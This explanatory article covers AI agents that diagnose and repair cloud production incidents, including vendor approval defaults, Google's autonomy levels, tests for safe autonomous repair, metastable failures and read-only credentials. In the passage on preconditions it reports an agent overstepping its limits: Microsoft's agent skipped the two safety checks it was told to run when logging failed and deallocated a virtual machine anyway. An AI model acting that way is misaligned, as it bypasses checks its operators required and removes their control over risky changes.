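# AI agents that repair cloud systems: what they can safely fix alone and how they fail

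## What happens when an alarm goes to an AI agent

An AI agent for cloud operations is a program that receives alarms from a company's running software, searches for the cause and proposes or carries out a repair. A large language model, which is trained on text and can read and write prose and code, chooses each step. Amazon and Microsoft sell such agents to customers of their clouds (the computers, databases and networks that companies rent), and Google has built one for its own systems. The agents take over part of a job that engineers do in shifts, often at night. The agents differ mainly in how much they may change without a person's approval.

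### The system and the people on call

Production is the engineers' term for the live systems that customers use, as opposed to test copies. A production system emits telemetry: metrics (numbers such as requests per second), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (records of one request's path through several services). Monitoring software watches the metrics and raises an alarm when one leaves its allowed range, for instance when more than 1% of requests fail. The alarm goes to the engineer on call, who must answer within minutes at any hour of the shift. For known alarms, many teams keep runbooks, also called playbooks, which list the graphs to open first, the usual causes and the command that restores service. Google named this work site reliability engineering (SRE), and the abbreviation appears in several product names.

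Much of this software runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads programs over many machines. Kubernetes runs a service as identical copies, called replicas, which share incoming requests. A deployment is the record that specifies how many replicas there should be and which version of the program they run. If a replica crashes, Kubernetes starts another. If an engineer changes the version in the deployment, Kubernetes replaces the old replicas a few at a time. Returning to an earlier version is called a rollback.

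### A checkout service at 03:07

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service has 40 replicas. Each normally holds 5 open connections to a database, so the service uses 200 of the 500 connections the database accepts. At 02:40 the shop's release system deploys a new version with a bug that leaves connections open after certain requests. Each replica leaks one connection about every 3.6 minutes, so the whole service leaks about 11 a minute and uses up the 300 spare connections in 27 minutes. At 03:07 the database rejects the next connection, customers can no longer pay, and the alarm on the checkout error rate fires.

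Adding replicas, the usual fix for a service that can't keep up, makes this problem worse. The new replicas need connections that the database doesn't have, and they leak connections too. With 60 replicas, the service would need 300 connections at rest and leak almost 17 more a minute, so even from a clean start it would hit the limit after 12 minutes instead of 27.

Restarting the replicas closes the leaked connections and brings the total back to 200. Checkout recovers immediately but fails again about 27 minutes later.

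Rolling back to the version from before 02:40 fixes the fault if the release didn't change the database schema (the layout of the tables and their columns). If it did, the old program may look for a column that no longer exists, which would cause a new outage for the shop. The error rate and connection count don't show whether the schema changed, so a person or the agent has to check what the release contained.

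### From the alarm to the check

Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes its agent's routine as a fixed sequence: diagnose the problem, identify an action, check permissions, execute or propose the action, and verify that the fix worked. The other vendors' agents follow much the same order but differ in who does each step.

The DevOps Agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) starts investigating as soon as an alarm or a support ticket arrives, comparing telemetry with code and with the record of recent deployments. *AI in SRE*, an undated white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's own operations, describes a separate system called AI Alert, which intercepts an alarm before it reaches a human and has about two minutes to gather evidence. AI Alert queries monitoring data, logs, change records and maps of service dependencies in parallel, then attaches its findings to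 the alarm with links to the source data, but it can't change anything. For the checkout service, a search like this should find a release at 02:40, a connection count that climbs in a straight line from that time, and log lines about refused connections.

The agent diagnoses the problem by using telemetry, recent changes and the state of the system to form and test a hypothesis about the cause. Google's AI Operator, which answers the company's production alarms, runs several investigations in parallel and draws on examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. A useful hypothesis implies something the agent can still check. If the release caused the leak, the count should have been flat before 02:40, and the code change should affect how the program handles connections.

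The agent then proposes an action. AWS's agent writes plans with steps to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked and revert it. A decent plan for the shop would include the exact version to restore, the expected result that connections fall to about 200 and stay there, and the command to put the new version back if they don't.

Then a person or a set of rules approves the plan. An approver who sees only a "restart" button can't judge much, so Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, why they chose the action and how confident they were in it. AWS also records every reasoning step and action its agent takes.

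To carry out the repair, the agent at Google sends a request to an action gateway, a separate service with fixed rules, rather than running commands on production itself. After the change, AI Operator waits for a set period and checks the alarm again. If the alarm has cleared, the loop ends. Otherwise, the agent opens a new investigation, taking its first action into account, and works out another repair.

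An agent can escalate to a human at any point. AI Operator does so immediately when it can't identify the cause or when the situation is outside its permitted limits, and it posts its whole investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch. In the AWS product, an engineer can send the investigation, telemetry and draft plan to AWS support staff with one click.

### Restoring service and removing the cause

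A mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the underlying cause. Restarting the checkout replicas is a mitigation, but it doesn't fix the leak. The rollback goes further because it takes the faulty version out of production, but the bug remains in the source code and will return with the next release unless a developer fixes it first.

On-call engineers mitigate the problem first and look for the cause later, because customers are waiting, and that order makes sense for agents too. But it means a cleared alarm is weak evidence about the cause. At 03:15, after a restart, the shop's error rate looks the same as it would after a rollback.

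Rollback is becoming a riskier default. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants increase the number of changes that reach production, with some organisations aiming for up to four times the output. When dozens of changes have gone in since the last good version, going back to it removes all of them, including bug fixes and security patches. The white paper recommends more targeted fixes, such as feature flags (switches that turn off one piece of code without a new release) and quick patches for the single defect. This is a small worry for a shop with one release at 02:40, but a company that releases every few minutes would have to check what else a rollback removes before letting an agent perform one.

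### How an agent differs from a script

Automatic repair is older than language models. Kubernetes can restart a program that stops answering health checks, and an engineer can write a ten-line script that restarts a whole service whenever its error rate passes a limit. Such a script takes the same action every time its condition holds. It would restart the checkout replicas at 03:07, again at about 03:34, and so on until morning, with a short interruption each time. That would be a tolerable outcome for the shop. A different script, one that adds replicas when a service struggles, would do harm if it acted on the same evidence, and neither script can check which action is right.

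When an alarm goes to an AI agent, a program gives the language model the text of the alarm and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as querying a metric, searching the logs or listing recent releases. The model requests a tool, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to request another tool, and the cycle repeats until the model proposes an action or stops without proposing one. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google keeps the amount of text at each step to a minimum because a model may otherwise lose the context or make up facts during a long investigation.

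An AI agent can respond to a wider range of incidents than a script can. The same agent can choose a rollback in one incident and a restart in another, and it can follow evidence that no script's author foresaw. But it is less predictable. An engineer can read every line of a script before it runs, and the same input gives the same output. A language model's choices are probabilistic, so two runs on the same alarm can take different steps, and nobody can list in advance every command it might propose.

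Range helps only if the agent considers the circumstances as well as the symptom. AWS gives the example of an automated agent that sees a Kubernetes program restarting because it has hit its memory limit, and doubles the memory. This is a good repair when the service is otherwise stable, but during a release it adds a second change, so engineers who later see the service misbehave have two possible causes to investigate instead of one.

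### Google's autonomy levels

Google grades its agents from L0 to L4, according to which parts of the loop a human still performs. Monitoring is automatic at every level, and at L0 a human does everything from the alarm onwards.

| Level | What runs automatically | What a human does | What gates the step up to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitoring | Investigates, approves, executes | Nothing: the starting point |
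| L1, assisted | Monitoring and investigation | Approves every action and carries it out | Tools that can investigate exist, and engineers use them |
| L2, partial autonomy | Monitoring, investigation and execution | Approves each plan before it runs | Confidence that the system reliably proposes correct actions, and a safe path for executing them |
| L3, high autonomy | The above plus approval, for specific and well-defined scenarios | Handles novel situations that need several steps | Demonstrated high precision and reliability, and robust safety controls |
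| L4, full autonomy | The whole incident, including a change of course when a first action fails | Has no fixed part in the incident | Ability to resolve complex incidents in several steps, from start to finish |

An agent's level depends on the scenario. The same agent can act at L3 on a known, harmless fault and at L2 on everything else. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat L2 both as a stage of training and as the state an agent returns to when a safety check fails.

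The step from L2 to L3 is the one that removes the human from the moment of change, and Google calls it critical. Before an agent takes it, the agent must show sustained and statistically significant success on past incidents for which human experts have confirmed the right answer. The white paper gives no figure for how high that success rate must be, which leaves a company that wants to copy the scale to set its own. (Which problems qualify at all is a separate decision, and it comes before any test of the agent.)

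Even L1 has some measurable benefit. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis and found that the hypothesis alone cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. Its investigation dashboards, which assemble the relevant graphs and past incidents for the engineer, were associated with a reduction of roughly 44%, though only for "supported incidents", a selected group. Google reported both figures about its own tools without giving sample sizes, and neither figure measures how often the AI led engineers to the wrong repair.

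### What the products do by default

As of December 2026 the main vendors have settled on different defaults, and the differences matter most at three in the morning.

Some products propose actions and leave the decision to people. Resolve AI, a specialised vendor, requires explicit human approval for every action, according to its documentation, *Mitigation Actions*. AWS (2026) made AWS DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 as an agent that triages incidents autonomously and "guides teams to rapid resolution". For its first months after that release, it similarly left action to people, investigating incidents and writing plans for them to carry out.

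That changed on 25 August, when AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform, according to the product's change log, *What's new*. Read-only actions are available by default, but an administrator must turn on actions that create or modify resources. AWS wrote the accompanying set of permissions, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), for "operator-approved mutations".

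Takayama (2026), an engineer at the Japanese firm Classmethod, tried the feature within days and described the tests in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. Takayama had to register a role for the agent and then enable actions in the settings, and still had to click "Approve" before each change. In the first test, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not execute it, because that operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second test, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the proposed fix, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. The documentation that Takayama quotes also rules out some operations, including deleting resources, even with an operator's approval. Two staged faults can't establish how reliable the agent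 is, but they confirm how approval works in practice. With actions enabled, the agent is at L2 on Google's scale.

Customers can build a faster system from AWS's parts. AWS has published a design in which the agent sends its plan to Kiro CLI, a coding agent. Kiro CLI writes the fix and opens a pull request (a proposed code change that awaits review). The only human step is approving the pull request, which triggers the deployment.

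At re:Invent, its annual conference, in December 2026, AWS announced AWS Ops Agent, the successor to DevOps Agent. MarketBeat (2026), in a machine-written news report, says it is generally available and can review changes before production and help investigate and resolve issues. Functions for networking and cloud spending are still in preview. "Help resolve" could mean carrying out a change as well as writing a plan, so a company that moves to Ops Agent should check its approval settings rather than assume that DevOps Agent's rule still applies.

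Google's AI Operator, which works on Google's own systems, acts at L2 for critical operations, where a human engineer must accept the proposed mitigation, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it executes alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run across thousands of incidents, but they don't say how many it resolved or at which level. The white paper doesn't define exactly which incidents are critical and which are minor, but its examples of routine work are local capacity shortages and known, temporary task failures, so a checkout that refuses every customer is unlikely to count as minor.

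Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can act most independently on its default settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent defaults to Review, but an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles a given kind of incident, defaults to Autonomous. The agent-wide mode applies only where a plan has no mode of its own. A team that read only about the agent-wide default could easily believe that a person will always see a change before it happens. Despite the Autonomous default for plans, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, with two to four weeks of observation before switching a familiar pattern to Autonomous.

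In Review mode, approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent takes other actions, such as sending an email or posting to a chat channel, without approval unless the customer adds further rules. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent that lacks permission for a change has to ask a user for temporary access, according to the Learn site's edition of Microsoft's *Run modes*.

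What happens to the shop at 03:07 therefore depends on settings that someone chose, or left alone, weeks earlier. AWS DevOps Agent waits for an engineer to wake up and approve its plan. Azure SRE Agent applies its repair immediately if its response plan was left on the default and it has write permission on the checkout service, whether it has chosen the rollback, the restart or twenty more replicas.

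## Deciding which problems an agent may fix alone

Someone has to decide, before an incident occurs, which repairs an agent may carry out without approval. It is better to grant this permission by problem class, a set of incidents with the same recognisable signature and the same permitted repair, than by type of action. Restarting a program on a spare test machine harms nobody, while restarting a busy database can lose payments. After running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, Microsoft's engineers concluded that no policy can classify such changes from the command alone, because the same operation is routine or catastrophic depending on its target and the evidence behind it.

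### Five tests for a problem class

An agent can reasonably handle a class of problems alone if fixed rules can recognise the problem's signature, the possible damage has a known limit, the repair is reversible and harmless if repeated, a program can check whether the conditions for the repair are met, and a measurement shows whether it worked.

For the shop's connection leak, the signature could be a release within the past hour, a connection count that was flat before the release and has climbed since, and log lines about refused connections. A language model may detect the pattern first, but an ordinary program should confirm it. Otherwise the model's own diagnosis would determine whether it has permission to fix the problem.

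The blast radius of an action is everything it could affect if it goes wrong. Restarting one checkout replica could affect a fortieth of the checkout traffic, while changing the shared database could affect every service that uses it. Some research systems estimate the radius of each action as it comes up. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a framework that tries each repair in a copy of the system, predicts its blast radius and estimates whether a rollback would work before it allows any change to production. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers an agent for network operations, reports that no autonomous action went beyond its predicted radius. That is the right thing to measure, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many actions the agent took and how varied they were.

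An agent's actions need to be safe to repeat, because networks lose replies and the agent may send the same request twice. Suppose a shop runs 40 replicas of a service and needs 60. If the agent asks for 20 more, gets no reply and asks again, the shop can end up with 80. If it asks for a total of 60, the second request changes nothing. Undo commands also need testing beforehand, since an untried one may not work during an outage.

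Preconditions are facts about the system that a program can check just before the change. At Google, draining a cell means removing it from the load balancer so that its traffic goes elsewhere. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that this may be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk during a regional peak, so Google's control software checks the available capacity first. A check that returns no result has to count as a failure. Microsoft's engineers told their agent to run five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its hardware. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

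To check its work, an agent needs a measure that distinguishes a real repair from a temporary one. At the shop, the connection count can do this within minutes, but the error rate can't. Five minutes after a rollback the count is still about 200, while five minutes after a restart the leak has already pushed it to about 255.

### Eight common repairs against the tests

The table applies the tests to repairs that on-call engineers often make. The verdicts are rules of thumb for a typical service, and a company's architecture can change any of them. A stateless replica is one that keeps no data of its own.

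| Repair | Signature | Blast radius | Undo and repeat | Check first | Sign of success | Without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stateless replica | One replica fails its health check, the rest pass | That replica's share of traffic | Nothing to undo; repeats need a limit | The other replicas can carry the load | The replica passes its checks and keeps passing | Yes |
| Roll back a release | Errors start soon after one release | All users of the service | Redeploy the newer version; repeats are harmless if the request names a version | No change to schema or data format, no later releases | Errors and resource use return to earlier levels | Yes, if every check passes |
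| Drain traffic from a site | Errors at one site only | Every site that takes over the traffic | Send the traffic back; repeats are harmless | Spare capacity at the other sites right now | Errors fall and the other sites stay within limits | Yes, with spare capacity |
| Add capacity | Demand and delays rise together, with no recent release | The service and everything it calls | Remove the extra replicas; repeats are harmless if the request names a total | Database connections, quotas, cost | Delays fall and the database stays within limits | Yes, up to a fixed total |
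| Free disk space | A known temporary folder fills the disk | One machine, or lost records if the path is wrong | No undo; repeats are harmless | The folder is on a fixed list and its files are reproducible | Free space rises and stays up | Only for reproducible files |
| Fail over a database to its standby copy | Several observers can't reach the main copy | Every service that uses the data | Switching back is a second risky change; repeats can bounce between copies | The standby has all recent writes and the old main copy is off | Writes succeed on exactly one copy | No |
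| Change permissions | "Access denied" errors, which a correct refusal also produces | Everything the identity can reach | Revoking access doesn't reverse what someone did with it | None that rules can settle | None: the request succeeds whether or not the grant was right | No |
| Delete storage | None reliable: rarely used data looks unused | All the data | No undo | A tested backup and the owner's consent | None that shows nobody needed the data | No |

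*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, classifies repairs in much the same way. It counts a mitigation as low-risk if its rollback is well tested. It counts schema migrations, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits as high-risk, because they alter what the rest of the system relies on or have side effects that appear much later. The survey also warns against repairs that break the rules distributed programs use to agree on a leader. This is the main objection to letting an agent fail over a database. Many databases have a built-in way to choose one main copy, and an agent that switches copies with its own commands can leave two copies accepting different orders.

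Products may not treat permission changes separately from other changes. Microsoft's product blocks deletion in every mode, but its documentation classes both creating a role assignment and restarting a web application as "write commands". An agent in Autonomous mode runs either command immediately if its identity allows it. A team that wants the agent to restart applications but not assign roles without approval therefore has to withhold the right to assign roles when it sets up the identity.

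### How a routine fix turns dangerous

Restarting replicas under overload can take down a whole service, even though a restart looks like the safest repair in the table. For example, at the shop's evening peak, its 40 replicas can each handle 25 requests a second, or 1,000 in all, and customers are sending 700. An agent detects slow replicas and restarts 16 of them at once. The other 24 can handle only 600 requests a second, so a queue forms, customers' apps time out and resend their requests, and the load doubles to 1,400. When all 40 replicas are back, capacity is 1,000 again but the load is still 1,400, so the shop stays down even though every replica is working.

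Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, described the pattern in general terms. Brooker (2021), in a blog review, thought the paper overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering and operations research. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports to see how common the pattern was. Including one case from inside Twitter, they found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. The load and capacity figures in the shop example come from their paper, though in their example interference from other programs reduces the capacity.

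Two of the repairs that the table allows, restarting servers and adding capacity, are among the triggers of metastable failures. In one incident, engineers were restarting a database's servers one after another for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on what it had missed while the remaining servers carried its load. In December 2021, a planned capacity increase at AWS triggered a hidden bug, the internal network overloaded, and retries kept it overloaded in an outage of more than nine hours. Retries sustained over half of the failures in the study, and engineers most often recovered by shedding load, or deliberately turning requests away. Some also rebooted servers to clear the queues, so a restart can cause a metastable failure or help end one, depending on the state of the system.

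Restarting a cache can do similar damage. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second behind a cache that answers 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 reach the database. The database's answers then time out, so the cache never refills. An agent that treats the cache as a stateless program would consider it safe to restart.

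In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to a cycle in which each component stabilises itself in a way that destabilises another. For example, a client retries to get its answer, and the retries slow the server for everyone. In one of their cases, the number of active servers at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users kept rising and falling, so monitoring only delays and errors could miss this kind of failure. A repair agent that adds or restarts servers whenever a metric looks bad can become another component in such a cycle.

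A rollback can go wrong because the release changed the database schema, or because data has built up since the release that the old program can't handle. Suppose the shop's 02:40 release also stores orders in a new format. A rollback at 02:41 would do little harm, but by 03:07 the database holds 27 minutes of orders that the old program can't read or, worse, misreads. The release system could record whether each release is safe to roll back and until when, with a missing record treated as unsafe. This information has to come from the developers who wrote the release, because the telemetry doesn't contain it.

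Google calls the risk that a rollback also removes later, unrelated changes the intervening pull request problem. The risk grows as releases become more frequent. The shop took 27 minutes to notice its fault. In that time, about three more changes would have gone in at six an hour, and about 11 at 24 an hour. The table's condition "no later releases" then fails almost every time, so the agent may no longer make a repair alone that it once could, although nobody has changed the agent. Of the replacements that Papapanagiotou and colleagues suggest, switching off a feature flag still passes the tests, because it affects one piece of code and anyone can switch it on again. A patch that an AI system writes during the incident doesn't pass, because nobody can approve it in advance.

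### What a proof of safety covers

An action is "provably safe" if a proof shows that it can't lead to a defined harm, as long as the system behaves like the proof's model and the listed preconditions hold. The proof doesn't cover other harms, or cases where the model is wrong or a precondition fails. Automated reasoning tools can produce such a proof for every action that an agent has permission to take.

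Huang and colleagues prove that a system can't enter a metastable failure if the combined effect of all triggers stays below the gap between its normal capacity and its normal load. The shop's gap at its evening peak is 300 requests a second, which equals 12 replicas. A rule that keeps no more than 11 replicas out of service removes capacity for at most 275 requests a second, which stays below the gap. If traffic also rises by 50 requests a second during the restart, the combined effect is 325, and the proof no longer rules out a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues found more than one trigger in 45% of their cases.

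A second theorem doesn't require an estimate of the trigger's size. If each client may retry a request at most twice, retries can at most triple the load. A system whose normal load is below a third of its capacity will therefore always recover once the trigger is gone, as long as the overload doesn't also reduce the capacity. For the shop, that limit would be 333 requests a second. It runs at 700, as most businesses would, because staying below the limit would mean paying for more than twice as many replicas.

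Both theorems describe a system with one load and one capacity, so they leave out the shop's database, which has 500 connections. A proof about replicas alone would allow the increase from 40 to 60 that makes the leak worse. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use a richer model and prove that their redesigned cluster manager avoids metastable failures. Their proof holds only against a specified adversary, which is a description of the shocks the outside world can deliver. They expect the field to develop like security research, in which new adversaries expose new weaknesses. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. Such predictions could give an agent a better precondition than a fixed number of replicas. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues called a systematic defence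 against unknown metastable failures an open problem. Later work has made progress on it but has not solved it.

A proof that a repair is safe doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. Suppose someone proves that rolling back the shop's release can't lose data or overload anything. If the real cause is a failing disk in the database server, the proof still holds, but the rollback won't fix the problem and customers still can't pay. Proofs and preconditions limit the damage a wrong repair can do, while the chance that a repair is the right one depends on the evidence for the diagnosis.

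### How sure the agent has to be

Those two quantities are enough for a rule about when to act. Let G be the gain from a correct repair compared with waiting for a person, H the extra harm from a wrong one, and p the probability that the repair is right. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)H on average, and waiting is worth zero by definition. Acting is better when pG is larger than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

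p > H / (G + H).

Suppose a correct repair at 03:07 saves the shop $5,000 in sales it would lose while an engineer wakes up and logs in. If a wrong repair costs $2,000 in extra downtime, the threshold is 2,000 / 7,000, or 0.29. The agent should then try some repairs that are more likely wrong than right, because a correct repair saves more than a wrong one loses. If a wrong repair destroys data worth $2 million, the threshold is 2,000,000 / 2,005,000, or 0.9975, and the agent may be wrong only once in about 400 attempts.

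Wrong repairs in the same class often do very different amounts of harm, so a precondition that prevents the worst ones can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose most wrong repairs in a class cost $2,000 but one in 50 destroys the $2 million of data. The average H is about $42,000, and the threshold is 0.89. If a check on the release record reduces the data losses to one wrong repair in 10,000, the average H drops to about $2,200 and the threshold to 0.31. A much less reliable agent can then handle this class, even though the check doesn't improve the diagnosis.

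The formula depends above all on calibration. An agent is calibrated if about 95% of the repairs it gives a 95% chance of being right are right, and likewise for other percentages. If H is $50,000, the threshold is 0.91. An agent that reports 95% and is right 95% of the time then gains the shop an average of $2,250 per incident. If it reports 95% but is right only 80% of the time, it still acts, and the shop loses an average of $6,000 per incident. It is safer to set p to the measured success rate of past repairs in the same class, although a class with a threshold of 0.9975 would need more than a thousand cases without an error to justify letting the agent act alone.

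The formula also assumes that a repair is either right or wrong, that someone can put prices on G and H, and that the company cares only about the average outcome. A small company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss should demand more than 0.9975. The formula also treats each incident separately. If one agent manages 200 services and misreads a common fault, it can make the same mistake in all of them on the same night, so H for all the services together is far larger than the estimate for any one of them.

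### A policy that can decline to act

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that decides whether to act at all. Besides making repairs, it can escalate to a human, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It earns a point for a resolved incident, nothing for a partial repair or an escalation, and a penalty for a failed repair. The policy learns to maximise its score while keeping the average rate of false remediation (repairs that fail or make things worse) within a limit set by the operator. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process.

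For each candidate repair, the policy estimates the blast radius, the chance that a rollback would fail, and its own uncertainty, which it measures by how far five separately trained models disagree. It rejects any repair that exceeds one of the three limits. It ranks the rest by a learned value and by how well the repair worked in similar past incidents, and it executes the top-ranked repair only if that looks better than escalating. The three estimates are kept separate because repairs that are equally likely to succeed can carry different risks. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of success, but in the paper's example the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 against 0.10 for the cache, and a reversibility of 0.25 against 0.98.

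Dai and colleagues tested the policy on Train Ticket, an open benchmark application made of 41 small services. They injected 11 kinds of fault, one service at a time, and allowed 12 repairs. Each repair ran in an isolated copy and counted as a success if the metrics recovered within 60 seconds. The data cover 8,320 decisions from 1,664 events. The policy learned from records generated by a simulated operator, not real engineers.

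In one event, a network fault cut off the payment service. The runbook selected a restart of a service that held payment data, which could have corrupted transactions in progress. The policy scored the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, just above its limit of 0.55, so it drained the service's connections instead. The incident was over in 52 seconds.

The table gives the overall results. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that the paper's false-remediation rate counts every decision, including those sent to a human, as the paper's definition of cost suggests.

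| System | Escalated | Resolved, including by humans | False remediation | Failures per executed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 0% | 76.1% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Language model without risk checks | 0% | 72.4% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Dai and colleagues' policy with a fixed escalation threshold | 43.8% | 77.9% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Full policy, 5% budget | 48.2% | 80.3% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Full policy, 10% budget | 36.5% | 78.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% |
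| Full policy, 20% budget | 18.4% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 19.9% |

At its main setting, the policy hands 36.5% of decisions to a human and has a false-remediation rate of 11.4%, which is 39% lower than the runbook's. Most of that reduction comes from acting less often. The repairs it executes fail about as often as the runbook's, and a runbook that passed 36.5% of its incidents to a human at random would have had a rate of 11.6%. The policy does choose better than other learned policies that escalate equally often, which had rates of 13.8% to 14.8%.

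It also exceeded its own limit on false remediation, with a rate of 11.2% against a limit of 10%. Dai and colleagues derive a bound on the rate but call it "a behavioral-control argument, not a formal guarantee", because it assumes that past records cover every situation the policy will meet, which nobody can verify in practice. Wrong diagnoses raise the rate further, to 15.1% when the researchers replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents.

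Some features of the test make the policy look better than it is. The 60-second rule would count a restart of the leaking checkout service as a success, although the service would fail again 27 minutes later. Every event contained a fault, so the test didn't measure whether the policy leaves a healthy system alone. The policy's list of repairs also leaves out any that need a value filled in, such as the rollback to a particular version that the shop needs.

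The policy also escalates less when the people on call are busy, sending them 27.8% of decisions at a medium workload and 2.8% at a high one. This is defensible because a longer wait for a human increases G. But engineers tend to be busiest during large outages, when systems are short of capacity and an ordinary restart can do the most harm. A company that copies this approach should also raise its estimate of H during those hours, or the agent will have the most freedom to act during large outages.

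### Whether scripts could do the same job

One objection to applying the five tests strictly is that if fixed rules can recognise the problem and the repair is known in advance, a script could do the work without the cost and unpredictability of a language model. The Train Ticket results support this objection. The fixed runbook resolved more incidents than the unconstrained language model and made fewer false repairs, and the elaborate policy beat the runbook mainly by calling for help.

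Vendors answer that agents look at more than the alarm. In TechTarget's *AI Agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of the vendor Komodor, says its product can solve about 30% of cases on its own and only notify a human. This is a seller's estimate, and scripts already handle part of the work he gives as examples, which includes rollbacks, restarts and scaling. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) argues that human approval and static rules won't keep up as infrastructure grows. It also reports a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals on AI in networking, in which 28.5% used autonomous actions, up from about 20% in earlier rounds. The increase shows growing trust, but it doesn't show whether the actions were right.

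The objection is correct for the simplest classes of incident. Kubernetes already restarts a crashed replica, and a language model would only add delay and another way to fail. An agent is useful when the repair is standard but choosing it takes more reading than a script's author can plan for. At the shop, that means linking the leak to the 02:40 release, checking the schema and naming the exact version to restore. The agent can do this reading and fill in the request, and fixed rules can then check the signature and the preconditions. When an incident matches no class, the agent's investigation still helps the engineer who takes over, whereas a script whose condition isn't met gives the engineer no findings to use.

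Sources disagree on how far to go beyond that. Meesala (2026), who built an agent and tested it on a simulated system, argues in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* that human approval for every production change should be a permanent part of the design. Microsoft's engineers think that approving each step leaves a person operating the system "one click at a time", and they want to make a much larger class of actions safe enough to run alone. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by its operation, target and evidence, but they call this the least settled part of their design. For now, they describe a boundary at which every change waits for a human. This is stricter than the product's documentation, where response plans are Autonomous by default.

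A company can decide by comparing the agent with the best script it could write for the same class of incident. If the script would be right 90% of the time and the agent 92%, then with a G of $5,000 and an H of $2,000 the agent adds $140 per incident over the script, and a month of such incidents may not cover the cost of supervising it. If no script can recognise the class, an agent that is right 80% of the time adds $3,600 per incident.

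## Giving the diagnosing agent read-only access

An AI agent reads far more than it changes. To trace the shop's failure to the 02:40 release, it might search the logs of several services, compare dozens of metrics and open the release record, but rolling back the release takes a single request. It also investigates incidents that it may never fix alone. A company can therefore give the diagnosing agent an identity with broad read-only access and reserve changes for a second identity, which has much narrower permissions and which the agent can't use. If the diagnosis is wrong, the immediate result is a wrong report, which harms customers only if a person or another program acts on it.

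### Separate identities for reading and changing

Every request to a cloud carries a credential that identifies the sender. The cloud checks the request against that identity's policies and rejects anything they don't allow. A read-only credential belongs to an identity whose policies let it inspect systems but not change them. This restriction is much stronger than telling the model in its prompt to change nothing, because the cloud rejects a forbidden call even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

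The more an agent's tools can do, the more it matters whose login the agent uses. One AWS server lets agents call more than 15,000 operations, and AWS reports that customers want such tools to work with their existing permissions rather than a separate set for AI. Reusing permissions is convenient, but an agent that connects with an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can. The audit log also becomes misleading, because if the agent restarts the checkout service, the log attributes the restart to the engineer.

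AWS manages permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM), where a program usually takes on an identity called a role for a limited time instead of logging in with a permanent password. In guidance that grades companies by maturity, AWS expects even a company at the early stage to give each agent its own role, with a consistent name and tags, and to log agents' activity separately from people's. At the next stage, organisation-wide rules help stop agents from taking on human roles. The guidance also warns that at the early stage "drift is common", meaning that policies which started narrow stop matching what the agent needs. At the shop, for example, an investigation might fail for lack of a permission, and someone might add it in a hurry and never remove it.

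Credentials should also expire quickly. AWS recommends issuing them for each task, with a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. The program that requests a credential can attach a session policy, which limits the agent for that session to actions that both the role and the policy allow. The shop's role might cover the logs of 200 services, while the session for the 03:07 alarm covers only checkout, its database and the release system. If that session's credential lasts 30 minutes and is stolen at 03:20, it stops working at 03:37. Expiry is less useful against an agent's own mistakes, since deleting a database takes seconds.

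A company that hosts agents on AWS's AgentCore service has to arrange this narrowing itself. The role it configures applies to everything the agent does, and AWS notes that the hosting settings can't reduce it for a single run, so the agent has to request narrower temporary credentials. It is better to put that request in the ordinary code around the model, because the model can choose its own limits badly.

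Other limits depend on where the resources are. Many companies keep production and test systems in separate AWS accounts, each with its own permissions. Kubernetes clusters have partitions called namespaces, so if the shop runs checkout and payroll in separate namespaces on the same cluster, a namespace limit can let the agent read checkout but not payroll. A condition on the region can also make a stolen credential useless in regions where the company runs nothing.

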